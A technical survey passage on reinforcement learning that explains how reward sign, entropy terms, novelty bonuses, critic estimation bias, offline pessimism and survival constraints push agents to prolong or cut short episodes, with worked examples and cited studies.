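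### A classifier that supplies the reward

In imitation learning, an agent learns from examples of an expert doing the task instead of from a hand-written reward. GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, alternates between training two networks, a classifier and the agent's policy. The classifier, D, estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the expert rather than the agent. The policy is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that increases with D, so the agent is rewarded for actions that the classifier can't distinguish from the expert's.

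*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) compares three formulas for turning D into a reward. The original GAIL uses −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Another common choice is log D, which is never positive. AIRL, a related method from 2017, adds the two, so its reward can have either sign. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Classifier output D | −log(1 − D) | log D | AIRL: log D − log(1 − D) |
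|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

The imitation rewards −log(1 − D), log D and AIRL's log D − log(1 − D) all rise with D, the classifier's estimate of the probability that a sample came from the expert. In episodes of fixed length, they therefore all encourage the agent to resemble the expert. When the agent can end the episode and termination has value zero, the average level of the reward also matters. At D = 0.5, where the classifier cannot tell the agent from the expert, −log(1 − D) is an alive bonus of 0.69 per step, which gives a survival weight of 69 at γ = 0.99. The weight is −69 for log D and zero for AIRL. More training doesn't remove the biases of −log(1 − D) and log D, because D approaches 0.5 as the imitation improves.

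AIRL's bias toward ending episodes is temporary. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so D is low and most rewards are negative. If D is 0.1 on every step and the discount factor is 0.99, ending the episode at once gives a return of -2.2, while continuing forever gives -220. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents at this stage commonly learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert. The agent may then see too little of the task to improve.

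They also point out that users in effect choose the formula to suit the task, using −log(1 − D) when the agent should survive and log D when it should finish quickly. This puts knowledge of the task into a reward that is supposed to come from the demonstrations.

### The three-state example

Kostrikov and colleagues show the effect of the positive formula in a task with three states. The third state is the goal, which ends the episode. From state 1 the agent can only move to state 2, and from state 2 it can move back to state 1 or to the goal. The expert goes from 1 to 2 to the goal. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal.

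The best possible classifier depends on how often each move appears in the two sets of runs:

- The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the looping agent's, so D = 1/2.
- The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3.
- The expert never moves back, so D = 0 for that move.

With the reward −log(1 − D), the three moves earn 0.301, 0.477 and 0. The paper's values of 0.3 and 0.477 are base-10 logarithms, although it doesn't mention this. Natural logarithms give 0.69 and 1.10. The choice of base multiplies every reward by the same factor, so it doesn't change which policy is better. At γ = 0.99 the returns are

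expert: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.773

loop: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99^2 × 0.301 + 0.99^3 × 0.477 = 1.059

The loop earns more than the behaviour it is supposed to imitate. In general, the expert's return is higher only if

reward for moving from 1 to 2 < [(1 − γ^2)/γ] × reward for reaching the goal

At γ = 0.99 the factor in brackets is 0.0201, so the reward for moving from 1 to 2 would have to be below 0.0096 for the expert's route to be better, but it is 0.301. With these rewards, the expert's route is better only if γ is below about 0.73.

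The classifier keeps learning, which complicates the example. If the agent looped forever, only the expert would make the move to the goal. D for that move would approach 1, and −log(1 − D), which has no upper bound, would grow until finishing earned more than looping. But in practice, implementations cap the reward. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, analyse the capped case by assuming that every expert action earns R and every other action earns 0.

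An agent one step from the goal can finish and earn R. It can also alternate between a wrong action and a right one forever, which earns

γR + γ^3 R + γ^5 R + … = γR/(1 − γ^2)

Looping is at least as good as finishing when γ is 0.618 or more. At γ = 0.99 it is worth almost 50 times as much. The classifier in this argument is never wrong, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't solve the problem.

### Learning from the sign alone

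Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much the reward formula −log(1 − D) alone contributes by fixing the classifier's output, D, at 0.5 for every state and action. The agent saw no demonstrations and received the same reward on every step, but on Hopper, a one-legged robot, it scored about 1,000. This was roughly a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the expert's actions.

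A Hopper that stands still for a full episode also scores about 1,000, so the agent may have learned only to stay upright. Either way, a good score on Hopper is weak evidence that an imitation method has learned from its expert.

The same formula failed on a simulated robot arm, which had to touch one of three blocks as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. Even with 600 demonstrations from people wearing virtual-reality headsets, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour. Success ended the episode, so the agent stopped receiving positive rewards.

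Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found the same bias on a much larger scale. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, varying the reward formula and dozens of other settings. In five of the tasks, episode length varied and longer episodes went with better behaviour, for example because a robot had not fallen. With the usual reward of zero after an episode ended, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on these tasks. Its advantage disappeared when the agents learned a reward for the absorbing state, so it had evidently come from the sign of the reward rather than from better imitation.

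### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

That remedy comes from Kostrikov and colleagues. Their method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, adds an absorbing state after the end of every run, both the expert's and the agent's. An extra input tells the classifier whether a state is absorbing, and all the other inputs are then zero. The classifier can now compare how often the expert and the agent are in the absorbing state, and give it a reward in the same way as any other. If r_A is that reward, the last real step is worth

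r + γr_A + γ^2 r_A + … = r + γr_A/(1 − γ)

If the expert finishes sooner than the agent, the expert spends more time in the absorbing state, so the agent receives more reward for finishing. If the agent falls where the expert would have stayed upright, the absorbing state is more typical of the agent, so falling reduces its reward.

In the three-state task, this corrects the ranking. Suppose the classifier weights each step by its discount, including the endless steps after the goal. Against the looping agent, the best classifier gives D = 0.336 for moving from 1 to 2, and 0.505 both for reaching the goal and for remaining there. With rewards computed using base-10 logarithms, the expert's return is now 30.4 and the looping agent's is 30.0. Going back and forth forever would give a return of only 8.9.

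On the robot arm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. The formula above directly gives the value of ending an episode, but Kostrikov (2021) reports in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* that using it was significantly less stable than storing the absorbing steps with the other data and bootstrapping through them. A likely reason is that, at γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies every fluctuation in the classifier's reward by 99.

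### More than one way to end

A single absorbing state can't distinguish success from failure. Jena and colleagues tested this on small grid tasks where an episode could end in several ways. They use "survival bias" for the tendency to prolong episodes and "termination bias" for the tendency to cut them short. They propose a neutral reward, which can be positive or negative, and use log D − log(1 − D), the same form as AIRL's.

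Their argument uses the perfect classifier again, but wrong actions now earn −R instead of 0. An agent that alternates forever at the last step gets

−R + γR − γ^2 R + … = −R/(1 + γ)

which is always worse than the R it gets for finishing. Ending the episode early with a wrong action also earns −R at that step, where the expert earns R.

The first two tasks, Empty and DoorKey, end only when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only opening the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door before the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode in either case. DistShift ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava. The table shows the proportion of successful runs.

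| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log 0.5 on every step, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the positive reward, episodes always ran to the time limit. An agent given a constant negative reward solved the Empty task perfectly without any demonstrations, much as an agent given a constant positive reward had kept Hopper upright.

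Discriminator-Actor-Critic opened the right door in GoToDoor about as often as an agent choosing at random. The classifier's reward can still depend on which door the agent opens, but only at one step, while the absorbing state's reward adds up to about 99 times its one-step value at γ = 0.99. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method, with a different learning algorithm, so a weakness in that version could also have lowered its scores.

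The neutral reward did best, but the evidence that it beats log D is weak. Each result comes from three training runs, and the gaps on the last three tasks are small compared with the variation between test runs. Finishing quickly is also desirable in all five tasks. AIRL's early negative rewards encourage roughly that behavior, so these tests could not reveal the weakness Kostrikov and colleagues had described.

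### Paired tests and fixed-length episodes

A simple check for this kind of bias is to run a method on two tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes such a pair. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps or leave for a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave as soon as it can. The demonstrations show the right behaviour in each task, so an unbiased method should pass both tests.

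Of three published GAIL implementations, tested with 15 runs each, two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. A researcher who compared them on Hopper alone might have drawn the wrong conclusion about which one imitates best.

Learning from preferences was erratic on both tasks. Some runs matched the expert by luck, and others did no better than random. The implementation that Freire and colleagues tested compares stretches of behaviour of equal length, and in these tasks all such stretches have the same total reward. The comparisons therefore carry no information, and the learned reward keeps its initial values. The network's random starting weights thus set the constant that preference learning leaves undetermined, which determines whether the agent stays or leaves.

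The paper on *imitation* (2022), a software library for these methods, advises against testing them on episodes of varying length. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or preference learning on such a task. According to its current documentation, an algorithm can succeed in CartPole and MountainCar by learning only the sign of the reward.

The documentation also argues that learning a reward for the absorbing state doesn't fully fix these tests. It removes the built-in preference for one sign, but the rule for ending episodes still gives information about the task. If an episode ends whenever the robot falls, a method can learn from the endings alone that falling matters. The library allows exceptions, such as when the ending rule is trivial compared with the task (for example, a robot that must stay upright while solving a Rubik's cube).

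Fixed-length episodes have drawbacks too. The earlier experiments with TD3 on walking robots failed when episodes continued after a fall, and a 2025 study found that fixed lengths can also hurt in games.

### What imitation methods do now

That study, *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), used fixed episodes of 1,000 steps for simulated robots. For MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, it let episodes end normally because fixing their length made performance significantly worse. AIRL's formula did slightly better than GAIL's on the robots, but AIRL's formula and log D both did poorly on the games. Chirra and colleagues think the likely reason is that both gave mostly negative rewards, so agents gained by losing early. They did not test this separately, but it fits the difference between the two sets of tasks. It also suggests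 that the neutral reward's success on Jena and colleagues' grids doesn't carry over to tasks where the agent has to survive.

Some newer methods assign an explicit value to terminal states. IQ-Learn (2021) learns action values directly, derives the reward from them, and sets the value of terminal states to zero. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) shows that a common version of this training is equivalent to aiming for one fixed reward on the expert's steps and another on the agent's, which are 1 and −1 under one choice of settings.

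Under the old rule, an agent's step into a terminal state had a target of −1, while continuing at −1 per step had a value of −100 at γ = 0.99, so failing looked better than continuing. LS-IQ instead sets the absorbing state's value to −1/(1 − γ) = −100 for the agent, so the step into it also has a target of −100. For the expert's runs, the value is +100. These values are constants, which probably explains why the direct formula works here although it was unstable with a changing classifier.

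Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the change on a small task where an agent had to reach the centre of a square without entering a surrounding area that ended the episode. The expert never entered that area. The agent often failed to reach the centre under the old rule but solved the task under the new one. One version of IQ-Learn also did badly on Hopper, Walker2d and a simulated Atlas humanoid, where episodes can end when the robot falls. Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect the same bias, though the robot comparison alone doesn't isolate it. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ, including its treatment of absorbing states, to train drones to fly fast using cameras.

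Other recent work also assigns zero value to whatever follows the end of an episode. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) does this by setting the discount to 0 when an episode ends. A survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), still gives −log(1 − D) as GAIL's reward. It describes capping this reward to address its sharp growth as D approaches 1. The cap makes training more stable but leaves every reward positive.

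Walking robots often learn from a related method, adversarial motion priors, which rewards movement that resembles recorded motion. In *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) this reward lies between 0 and 1 before weighting:

1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)^2, or 0 if that is negative

Here D is a score, not a probability. A score of 1 earns the full reward, and a score of 0 still earns 0.75. At γ = 0.99, a constant reward of 0.75 would have a survival weight of 75. *DAMP* (2026), a method for humanoids, also clips its motion reward at zero.

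For a robot whose episodes end only when it falls, a bias towards survival is mostly helpful, and the motion reward partly serves as a hand-written alive bonus would. Both methods combine the motion reward with a separate task reward. In the first method, the task reward includes penalties, so the total can still be negative. In a task that ends on success, like the robot arm's, the same motion reward would give the agent a reason to delay finishing.

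Chirra and colleagues also searched for a better formula automatically. A language model proposed variations on the known formulas, and the search kept those whose trained agents ended up closest to the expert's behaviour. If x is the logarithm of how much more often the expert takes a step than the agent does, the best formula was

0.5 × sigmoid(x) × [tanh(x) + 1]

where sigmoid and tanh are both S-shaped functions. This reward is never negative, so it still favours survival, but it gives almost nothing for poor imitation. At x = −2, typical of a nearly random policy, it is 0.002, compared with 0.25 at x = 0. GAIL's reward at those two points is 0.13 and 0.69, so a nearly random policy still earns about a fifth as much for each step it survives as one that matches the expert.

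The search used a version of Space Invaders in which episodes could end early, so it may have selected a positive reward partly because survival helps in that game. That can't fully explain the formula's success, because it also gave a significantly higher average score than the older formulas on the simulated robots, where every episode had the same length regardless of what the agent did.

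## Survival incentives from entropy, novelty and pessimism

An agent can gain from a longer episode even when the task reward has no survival term. Many learning algorithms add their own terms, for example to encourage varied actions or to discourage guesses about unfamiliar situations. Some of these terms apply only while the episode continues, so they act like an alive bonus if positive and a penalty for staying alive if negative. The classifier rewards in imitation learning are a related case, but there the algorithm supplies the whole reward.

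### Entropy as a living reward

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is a popular algorithm for training robots. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, define its objective as the task reward plus α times the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choice of action is. The number α is the temperature. The critic's target for an ordinary step is

target = r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

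where Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the next action and π(a′|s′) is its probability density under the policy. The average of −log π is the entropy, H. On the step that ends an episode, the whole bracket drops out, including the entropy. The agent therefore collects αH in every state where it still has an action to choose, and nothing afterwards. If H were the same in every state, this would be a constant bonus with a survival weight of αH/(1 − γ).

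With a finite list of actions, entropy is never negative, so the term always favours longer episodes. Robots usually have continuous actions, such as motor torques, whose entropy can be positive or negative. A policy that picks uniformly from an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is negative if w is below 1. A uniformly random motor command between −1 and 1 has entropy log 2 = 0.69. If an engineer rescales the command to run from −0.1 to 0.1, the entropy becomes log 0.2 = −1.61. At α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, this changes the survival weight from 14 to −32, although the robot behaves exactly as before.

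Most current versions of SAC adjust α automatically. The designer sets a target entropy, and α falls while the policy is more random than the target and rises while it is less random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says the usual target is minus the number of action dimensions. For commands between −1 and 1, this target is equivalent to spreading each command evenly over about 18% of its range. Because the target is negative, a policy that reaches it receives a small penalty for every step it survives.

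Hopper has three motors, so its target entropy is −3. The table shows how the entropy term could change during training at γ = 0.99. The starting α of 1 comes from the official code, and the two later values are illustrative.

| Policy | α | Entropy | Extra reward per step | Survival weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 1 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 208 |
| Each command spread over half its range | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
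| At the target | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 | −30 |

Hopper's hand-written alive bonus has a survival weight of 100. The entropy term could therefore matter twice as much as the bonus early in training and cancel part of the bonus later. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) describes versions in which the target entropy falls during training, which makes the entropy penalty larger unless α shrinks enough to compensate.

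### A robot that did the splits

*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) calls this effect reward inflation. Its simplest test is a row of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, receives −0.05 per step, and can end the episode only by reaching the right end. Each action is a number between −1 and 1, and only values of 0.8 or more move the agent right.

With α fixed at 0.2, a random policy gets 0.14 per step from entropy, bringing its total reward to about 0.09 per step. At γ = 0.99, wandering forever yields a discounted return of about 9, and reaching the goal would end these rewards. A policy that always moves right also needs precise actions, so its entropy is at most −1.61 and the entropy term subtracts at least 0.32 per step.

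In nine runs with a fixed α, SAC made almost no progress. With automatic adjustment of α, it eventually succeeded every time but needed more experience than two modified versions, SACLite and SACZero. SACLite leaves entropy out of the critic's target and uses it only when updating the policy. SACZero subtracts the running average of the entropy reward, so surviving a step brings no extra reward on average. When Yu and colleagues changed the task so that reaching the right end no longer terminated the episode, all three versions did equally well, which is good evidence that the termination caused the problem.

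A simulated two-legged walker had similar trouble. It could earn a total of 300 for crossing the course, and it lost 100 if it fell. The walker has four motors, so at the initial α of 1 a random policy earns 2.77 per step from entropy. Walking earns only about 0.19 per step if the crossing takes the full 1,600 steps.

The SAC agent began doing the splits and staying on the ground without moving forward soon after 1 million training steps, when most episodes were reaching the time limit. The positive entropy reward had faded by about 1.2 million steps, but the policy was still performing poorly at 2 million. SACLite and SACZero got past this behaviour quickly.

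On Hopper, Walker2d and a four-legged robot, however, the three versions learned at nearly the same rate. These robots lose so much future reward when they fall that a modest change in the survival weight may not matter. Entropy rewards have other drawbacks too, since SAC also did worse than SACLite on two robot-arm tasks that had no terminal states. Yu and colleagues suggest that the changing entropy reward makes the critic's targets unstable or distracts the agent from the task.

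### Curiosity and the end-of-episode signal

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used a novelty reward, also called an exploration bonus, as the only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. A network predicted a compressed form of the next observation, and the agent's reward was the squared error of that prediction. The error is large in unfamiliar places and shrinks as the agent spends time there.

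A squared error used as a reward is never negative, so with a terminal value of zero it acts as a bonus for staying alive, even in dull parts of the game. Burda and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 per step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. An agent that has only learned to avoid the end of the episode could therefore appear to play well out of curiosity.

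To prevent this, they removed the end-of-episode signal. When the agent died, the game restarted, and the critic treated the opening screen as the next state:

target = r + γV(opening screen)

Death is then an ordinary transition, and how much the agent loses by dying depends on how interesting the opening is. Suppose the agent receives 0.5 per step where it is now, but after a restart would receive only 0.1 per step for the 100 steps it takes to get back. At γ = 0.99, continuing is worth 50 and restarting is worth 24.6, so dying loses about 25 before the one-step discount. With the end-of-episode signal in place, the agent would lose the full 50. A constant present in every prediction error cancels out of this comparison, because the agent keeps receiving it after death.

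The agents still avoided dying. Burda and colleagues explain that death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, each hit makes the pattern of bricks more complicated, while running out of lives restores the familiar wall. The incentive to survive came from the game's layout and would disappear if the opening were as novel as the rest.

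The main measure was game score, which can rise because an agent lives longer or because it plays better. Curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with one way of compressing the observations, and in 70% with another. In some games, such as Ice Hockey, they could do worse than random play. Forbes and colleagues' methods for taking back novelty rewards address a different problem, because they preserve the best policy for a task reward and these agents had no task reward.

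### Estimation errors next to an exact zero

The critic can create a survival incentive without any extra reward. Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms in the field, estimates a value for each action and bootstraps from whichever next action looks best:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Suppose each action's estimated value is correct on average but has a random error. The highest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for the best action, so on average it is at least as large as that action's true value. It is larger on average if errors sometimes make a worse action look best. A terminal state has no actions to compare and its value is fixed at zero, so it is not overestimated in this way.

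Let e be the average amount that taking the maximum adds, and assume it is the same in every state. Every step except the last then has a target that is too high by γe. Over an episode of N steps, the errors add up to

γe + γ^2 e + … + γ^(N−1) e = e(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ) − e

Averaged over runs, this is a survival term with weight e/(1 − γ), the same weight as an alive bonus of e. The −e at the end is the same for every policy.

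Haarnoja and colleagues train two critics and use the lower estimate to counteract the upward bias. The lower of two noisy estimates is too low on average, while the terminal value of zero has no error, so the underestimate can act as a penalty for staying alive. The table assumes equally good actions, independent normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and γ = 0.99.

| Estimate of the next state's value | Average error | Survival weight |
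|---|---|---|
| One critic, best of two actions | +0.056 | +5.6 |
| Lower of two critics, one fixed action | −0.056 | −5.6 |
| Lower of two critics, best of two actions | −0.010 | −1.0 |
| Lower of two critics, best of three actions | +0.013 | +1.3 |

Using two critics therefore doesn't guarantee a negative bias, because choosing among enough actions can make the bias positive again. SAC doesn't take an explicit maximum over actions, but its policy shifts towards actions with high estimates, which has a similar effect. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) uses the minimum of N estimates and finds that the bias moves from overestimation at N = 1 towards underestimation as N grows.

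Theory and small experiments support parts of this argument. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) proves that if the initial errors average zero, Q-learning's estimates never fall below the true values on average. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) finds less overestimation at lower discount factors, as the formula predicts.

*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) reruns a textbook example that comes closest to measuring the effect on termination directly. The agent can end the episode at once for a reward of exactly 0, or continue to a state with eight actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward that averages −0.1. Ending at once is better, but one of the eight actions usually looks good by luck. After 500 episodes, Q-learning still chose to continue nearly 10%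 of the time, almost twice the 5% that is correct for an agent that explores at random on 10% of its choices.

In that example, continuing adds only one step. No experiment with neural networks seems to have varied only the number of critics and counted how often episodes end early. The effect is probably small when a robot loses hundreds of points for falling, and more important when continuing and ending have nearly equal values.

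Kobayashi instead proposes deliberately setting the value after termination too low, whatever the sign of the rewards. This adds a survival term, which suits tasks where termination means failure.

### Learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions itself. If the critic overestimates an action that is rare in the data, no new experience will correct the error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the example of choosing among several options when one has only a few recorded results. That option may look best by chance, even if the data contain many good results for another.

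Pessimistic algorithms reduce this risk by lowering their estimates where data are scarce. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such method, pessimistic value iteration, which changes the target to

target = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − penalty

The penalty grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. It is often inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded examples, so an action with 100 examples gets one fifth the penalty of an action with 4.

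*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) showed that this penalty can matter more than the reward. Its example is a grid that contains a key, worth 1, and lava, worth −1. Recordings that touch the lava stop early, while the others continue to the end of the episode. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever.

The algorithm starts from pessimistic values, so it assumes the worst about whatever follows the end of a recording that stops early. To avoid this, the agent has to follow the longest recordings, which are the ones that reach the key. Li and colleagues replaced the true reward with three wrong ones: zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the negative of the true reward. The algorithm learned the same successful policy from all three. Behavioural cloning failed because copying an action that is common in the data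 can still lead to places where the recordings stop.

### The penalty as a survival weight

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a problem with a constraint: maximise the labelled reward without leaving the data. One way to write this is to subtract λ from the reward on every step whose state and action do not appear in the data. Suppose a policy stays in the data for N steps and never returns after leaving. The expected penalty is then

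−λE[γ^N]/(1 − γ) = [λ/(1 − γ)] × S − λ/(1 − γ)

where S is now the probability that the agent is still within the data at a random time. The last term is the same for every policy, so pessimism adds a survival weight of λ/(1 − γ). If the labelled reward is zero everywhere, this is all that the agent has to maximise.

With a negated reward, staying in the data yields a poor return, but the agent can estimate an even lower return for leaving. In the experiments with ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, estimated values could fall to twice the worst possible discounted return. The agent could therefore prefer even an endless run of the worst labelled reward to leaving the data.

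Staying in the data produces good behaviour only under some conditions. The theory requires that:

- the data cover everything the best policy does;
- the algorithm is pessimistic enough;
- the data have a positive bias, meaning that any policy that stays within them and does well on the labelled reward also does well on the true one.

A positive bias can arise if an excellent policy produced all the data, since the agent can then stay within the data only by copying that policy. It can also arise when better behaviour produces longer recordings, which Li and colleagues call a length bias. Stopping each recording when something goes wrong tends to create this length bias.

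### Results with the wrong rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets. D4RL scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The table shows ATAC's average score over ten runs, with the average episode length in brackets. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Copying it | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
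|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 1.2 (22) | 3.6 (93) | 5.6 (79) | 22.6 (714) | 18.4 (553) | 30.5 (959) |
| Hopper, medium policy | 44.3 (457) | 53.3 (541) | 84.8 (808) | 94.0 (1,000) | 92.3 (999) | 91.5 (998) |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 (197) | 26.7 (345) | 101.5 (1,000) | 65.7 (905) | 77.2 (909) | 48.1 (910) |
| Walker2d, medium policy | 62.0 (840) | 68.1 (895) | 86.8 (977) | 76.6 (1,000) | 76.8 (998) | 72.7 (1,000) |
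| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 (1,000) | 67.9 (1,000) | 91.5 (1,000) | 46.4 (1,000) | 44.9 (1,000) | 41.0 (1,000) |

On the medium Hopper data, all three wrong rewards gave higher scores and longer episodes than the true one. These recordings have a strong length bias, and they all come from a single policy that hops, so an agent that stays within the data also hops. The dataset from many policies offers more ways to stay upright, so the reward matters more. Falling doesn't end a HalfCheetah episode, so its recordings all have the same length, and the wrong rewards gave worse results than simple copying.

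Some agents probably survived by learning to stand still. A Hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps scores about 31 on D4RL's scale. ATAC scored 30.5 with negated rewards on the random-policy data, and PSPI, another strongly pessimistic algorithm, scored 31.0 on the data from many policies, with full-length episodes. Standing still fits the negated reward, which favours whichever way of staying in the data involves the least forward movement.

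Li and colleagues' claim that none of the wrong rewards encourages staying alive is not quite right, because the random rewards average 0.5 per step and would act as an alive bonus in an ordinary episode. The zero and negated rewards are stronger evidence, since neither contains such a bonus.

The true reward also influenced the results indirectly, although the agents never received it. For each dataset and each wrong reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings that affect the degree of pessimism and kept the one that scored best under the true reward. An engineer who can't measure true performance might get worse results.

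Other algorithms were less robust. On the medium Walker2d data, CQL, a popular method, scored 81.4 with the true reward but only 2.0 with zero rewards, and its episodes shrank from 991 steps to 105. IQL, also popular, fell less, from 78.4 to 62.8. The rewards barely affected Decision Transformer, but it doesn't explicitly maximise return, so its results provide little evidence about pessimism.

### Survival as staying within the data

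Before training on the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed every recorded fall from the Hopper and Walker2d data. Otherwise, each fall would have led to an absorbing state that counted as part of the data, and an agent could have stayed within the data by falling over. The removal didn't explain ATAC's results, since ATAC performed about as well with the true reward whether or not the data included falls. But the incentive is to avoid anything missing from the data, so it discourages falling only if the data contains no falls.

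The robot-arm tasks in the same study show the difference even more clearly. A recording that reached the goal ended with a terminal flag, which implies that the agent stays at the goal forever, while a failed recording stopped after 500 steps. The agent therefore "survived" by finishing the task. With random or negated rewards, it could have earned more by wandering, but ATAC and PSPI generally succeeded at least as often as copying did. On a peg-insertion task, copying succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the negated one. Li and colleagues had added the terminal flags themselves. Without the flags, all recordings would have had the same length and the data would generally have had no positive bias.

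They also tested whether safe data produce safe agents by deleting every unsafe step from recordings of 16 simulated navigation tasks and training ATAC on the rest. The resulting agents stayed within the safety limit on about half of the tasks, roughly matching the best specialised methods. The theory guarantees safety only if some safe policy can stay within the remaining data, and it doesn't account for the difficulty of finding one.

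Later work has mostly treated the result as a problem for benchmarks. If an agent does well without the true reward, its score cannot show whether a method has learned that reward correctly. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first trains on all three wrong rewards and considers a dataset unsuitable if the agent still performs well. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports the score from a zero reward alongside its other results. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mostly avoids D4RL for this reason.

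The theoretical idea that pessimism keeps the policy within the data has held up. The analysis in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) relies on this being true regardless of which steps have reward labels.

In medicine, staying within the data may not keep a patient alive. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026), which uses a simulation based on the records of sepsis patients, notes that an unsupported treatment is one doctors rarely gave, not necessarily an unsafe one. A common treatment can also be harmful, and a pessimistic agent may keep choosing it because the records contain many examples of it. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in data could persist in the same way, and that changing the reward labels would not easily remove them.

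## Survival as a training constraint

Pessimistic offline agents behave as if they were constrained to stay within their data. An engineer can also impose a constraint explicitly, by requiring the agent to reach a minimum survival probability. The training procedure then sets the weight on survival automatically, and keeps raising it while the agent falls short of that minimum.

### A weight that adjusts itself

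In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its return while keeping a second quantity within a limit. The second quantity is usually a cost, such as wear on a robot's joints. With survival in its place, the problem is

maximise (1 − γ) × return, subject to S ≥ ρ

where ρ is the required survival probability. The factor 1 − γ turns the return into a weighted average of the reward per step. The usual way to solve such a problem is to move the requirement into the objective:

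(1 − γ) × return + η × (S − ρ)

The Lagrange multiplier η is never negative. Since ηρ is the same for every policy, η is the survival weight. In the ordinary, unscaled return, the weight is η/(1 − γ).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned price, which rises while the agent breaks the limit and can fall once the agent is safely inside it. After each round of training, the update is

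new η = η + step size × (ρ − S), or 0 if that is negative

If the requirement is 0.95, the agent achieves 0.80 and the step size is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 per update. If the agent doesn't improve, the weight reaches 3 after 200 updates. At γ = 0.99, this corresponds to an unscaled weight of 300, three times that of Hopper's alive bonus.

The weight rises more slowly as survival improves and stops rising when S reaches 0.95. Above 0.95 it falls by at most 0.005 per update, the rate when the agent never fails (S = 1), so removing a weight of 3 takes at least 600 updates. An agent that always fails immediately raises the weight by up to 0.095 per update. A stricter survival requirement makes these rates more unequal.

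The shuttling robot from the discussion of discounting illustrates where the weight η can settle. In the version where a fall does not reduce its reward, the fast gait earns 3 per step with S = 0.513, and the careful gait earns 2 with S = 0.840. The careful gait becomes the better choice once η exceeds 1/(0.840 − 0.513), or about 3.05.

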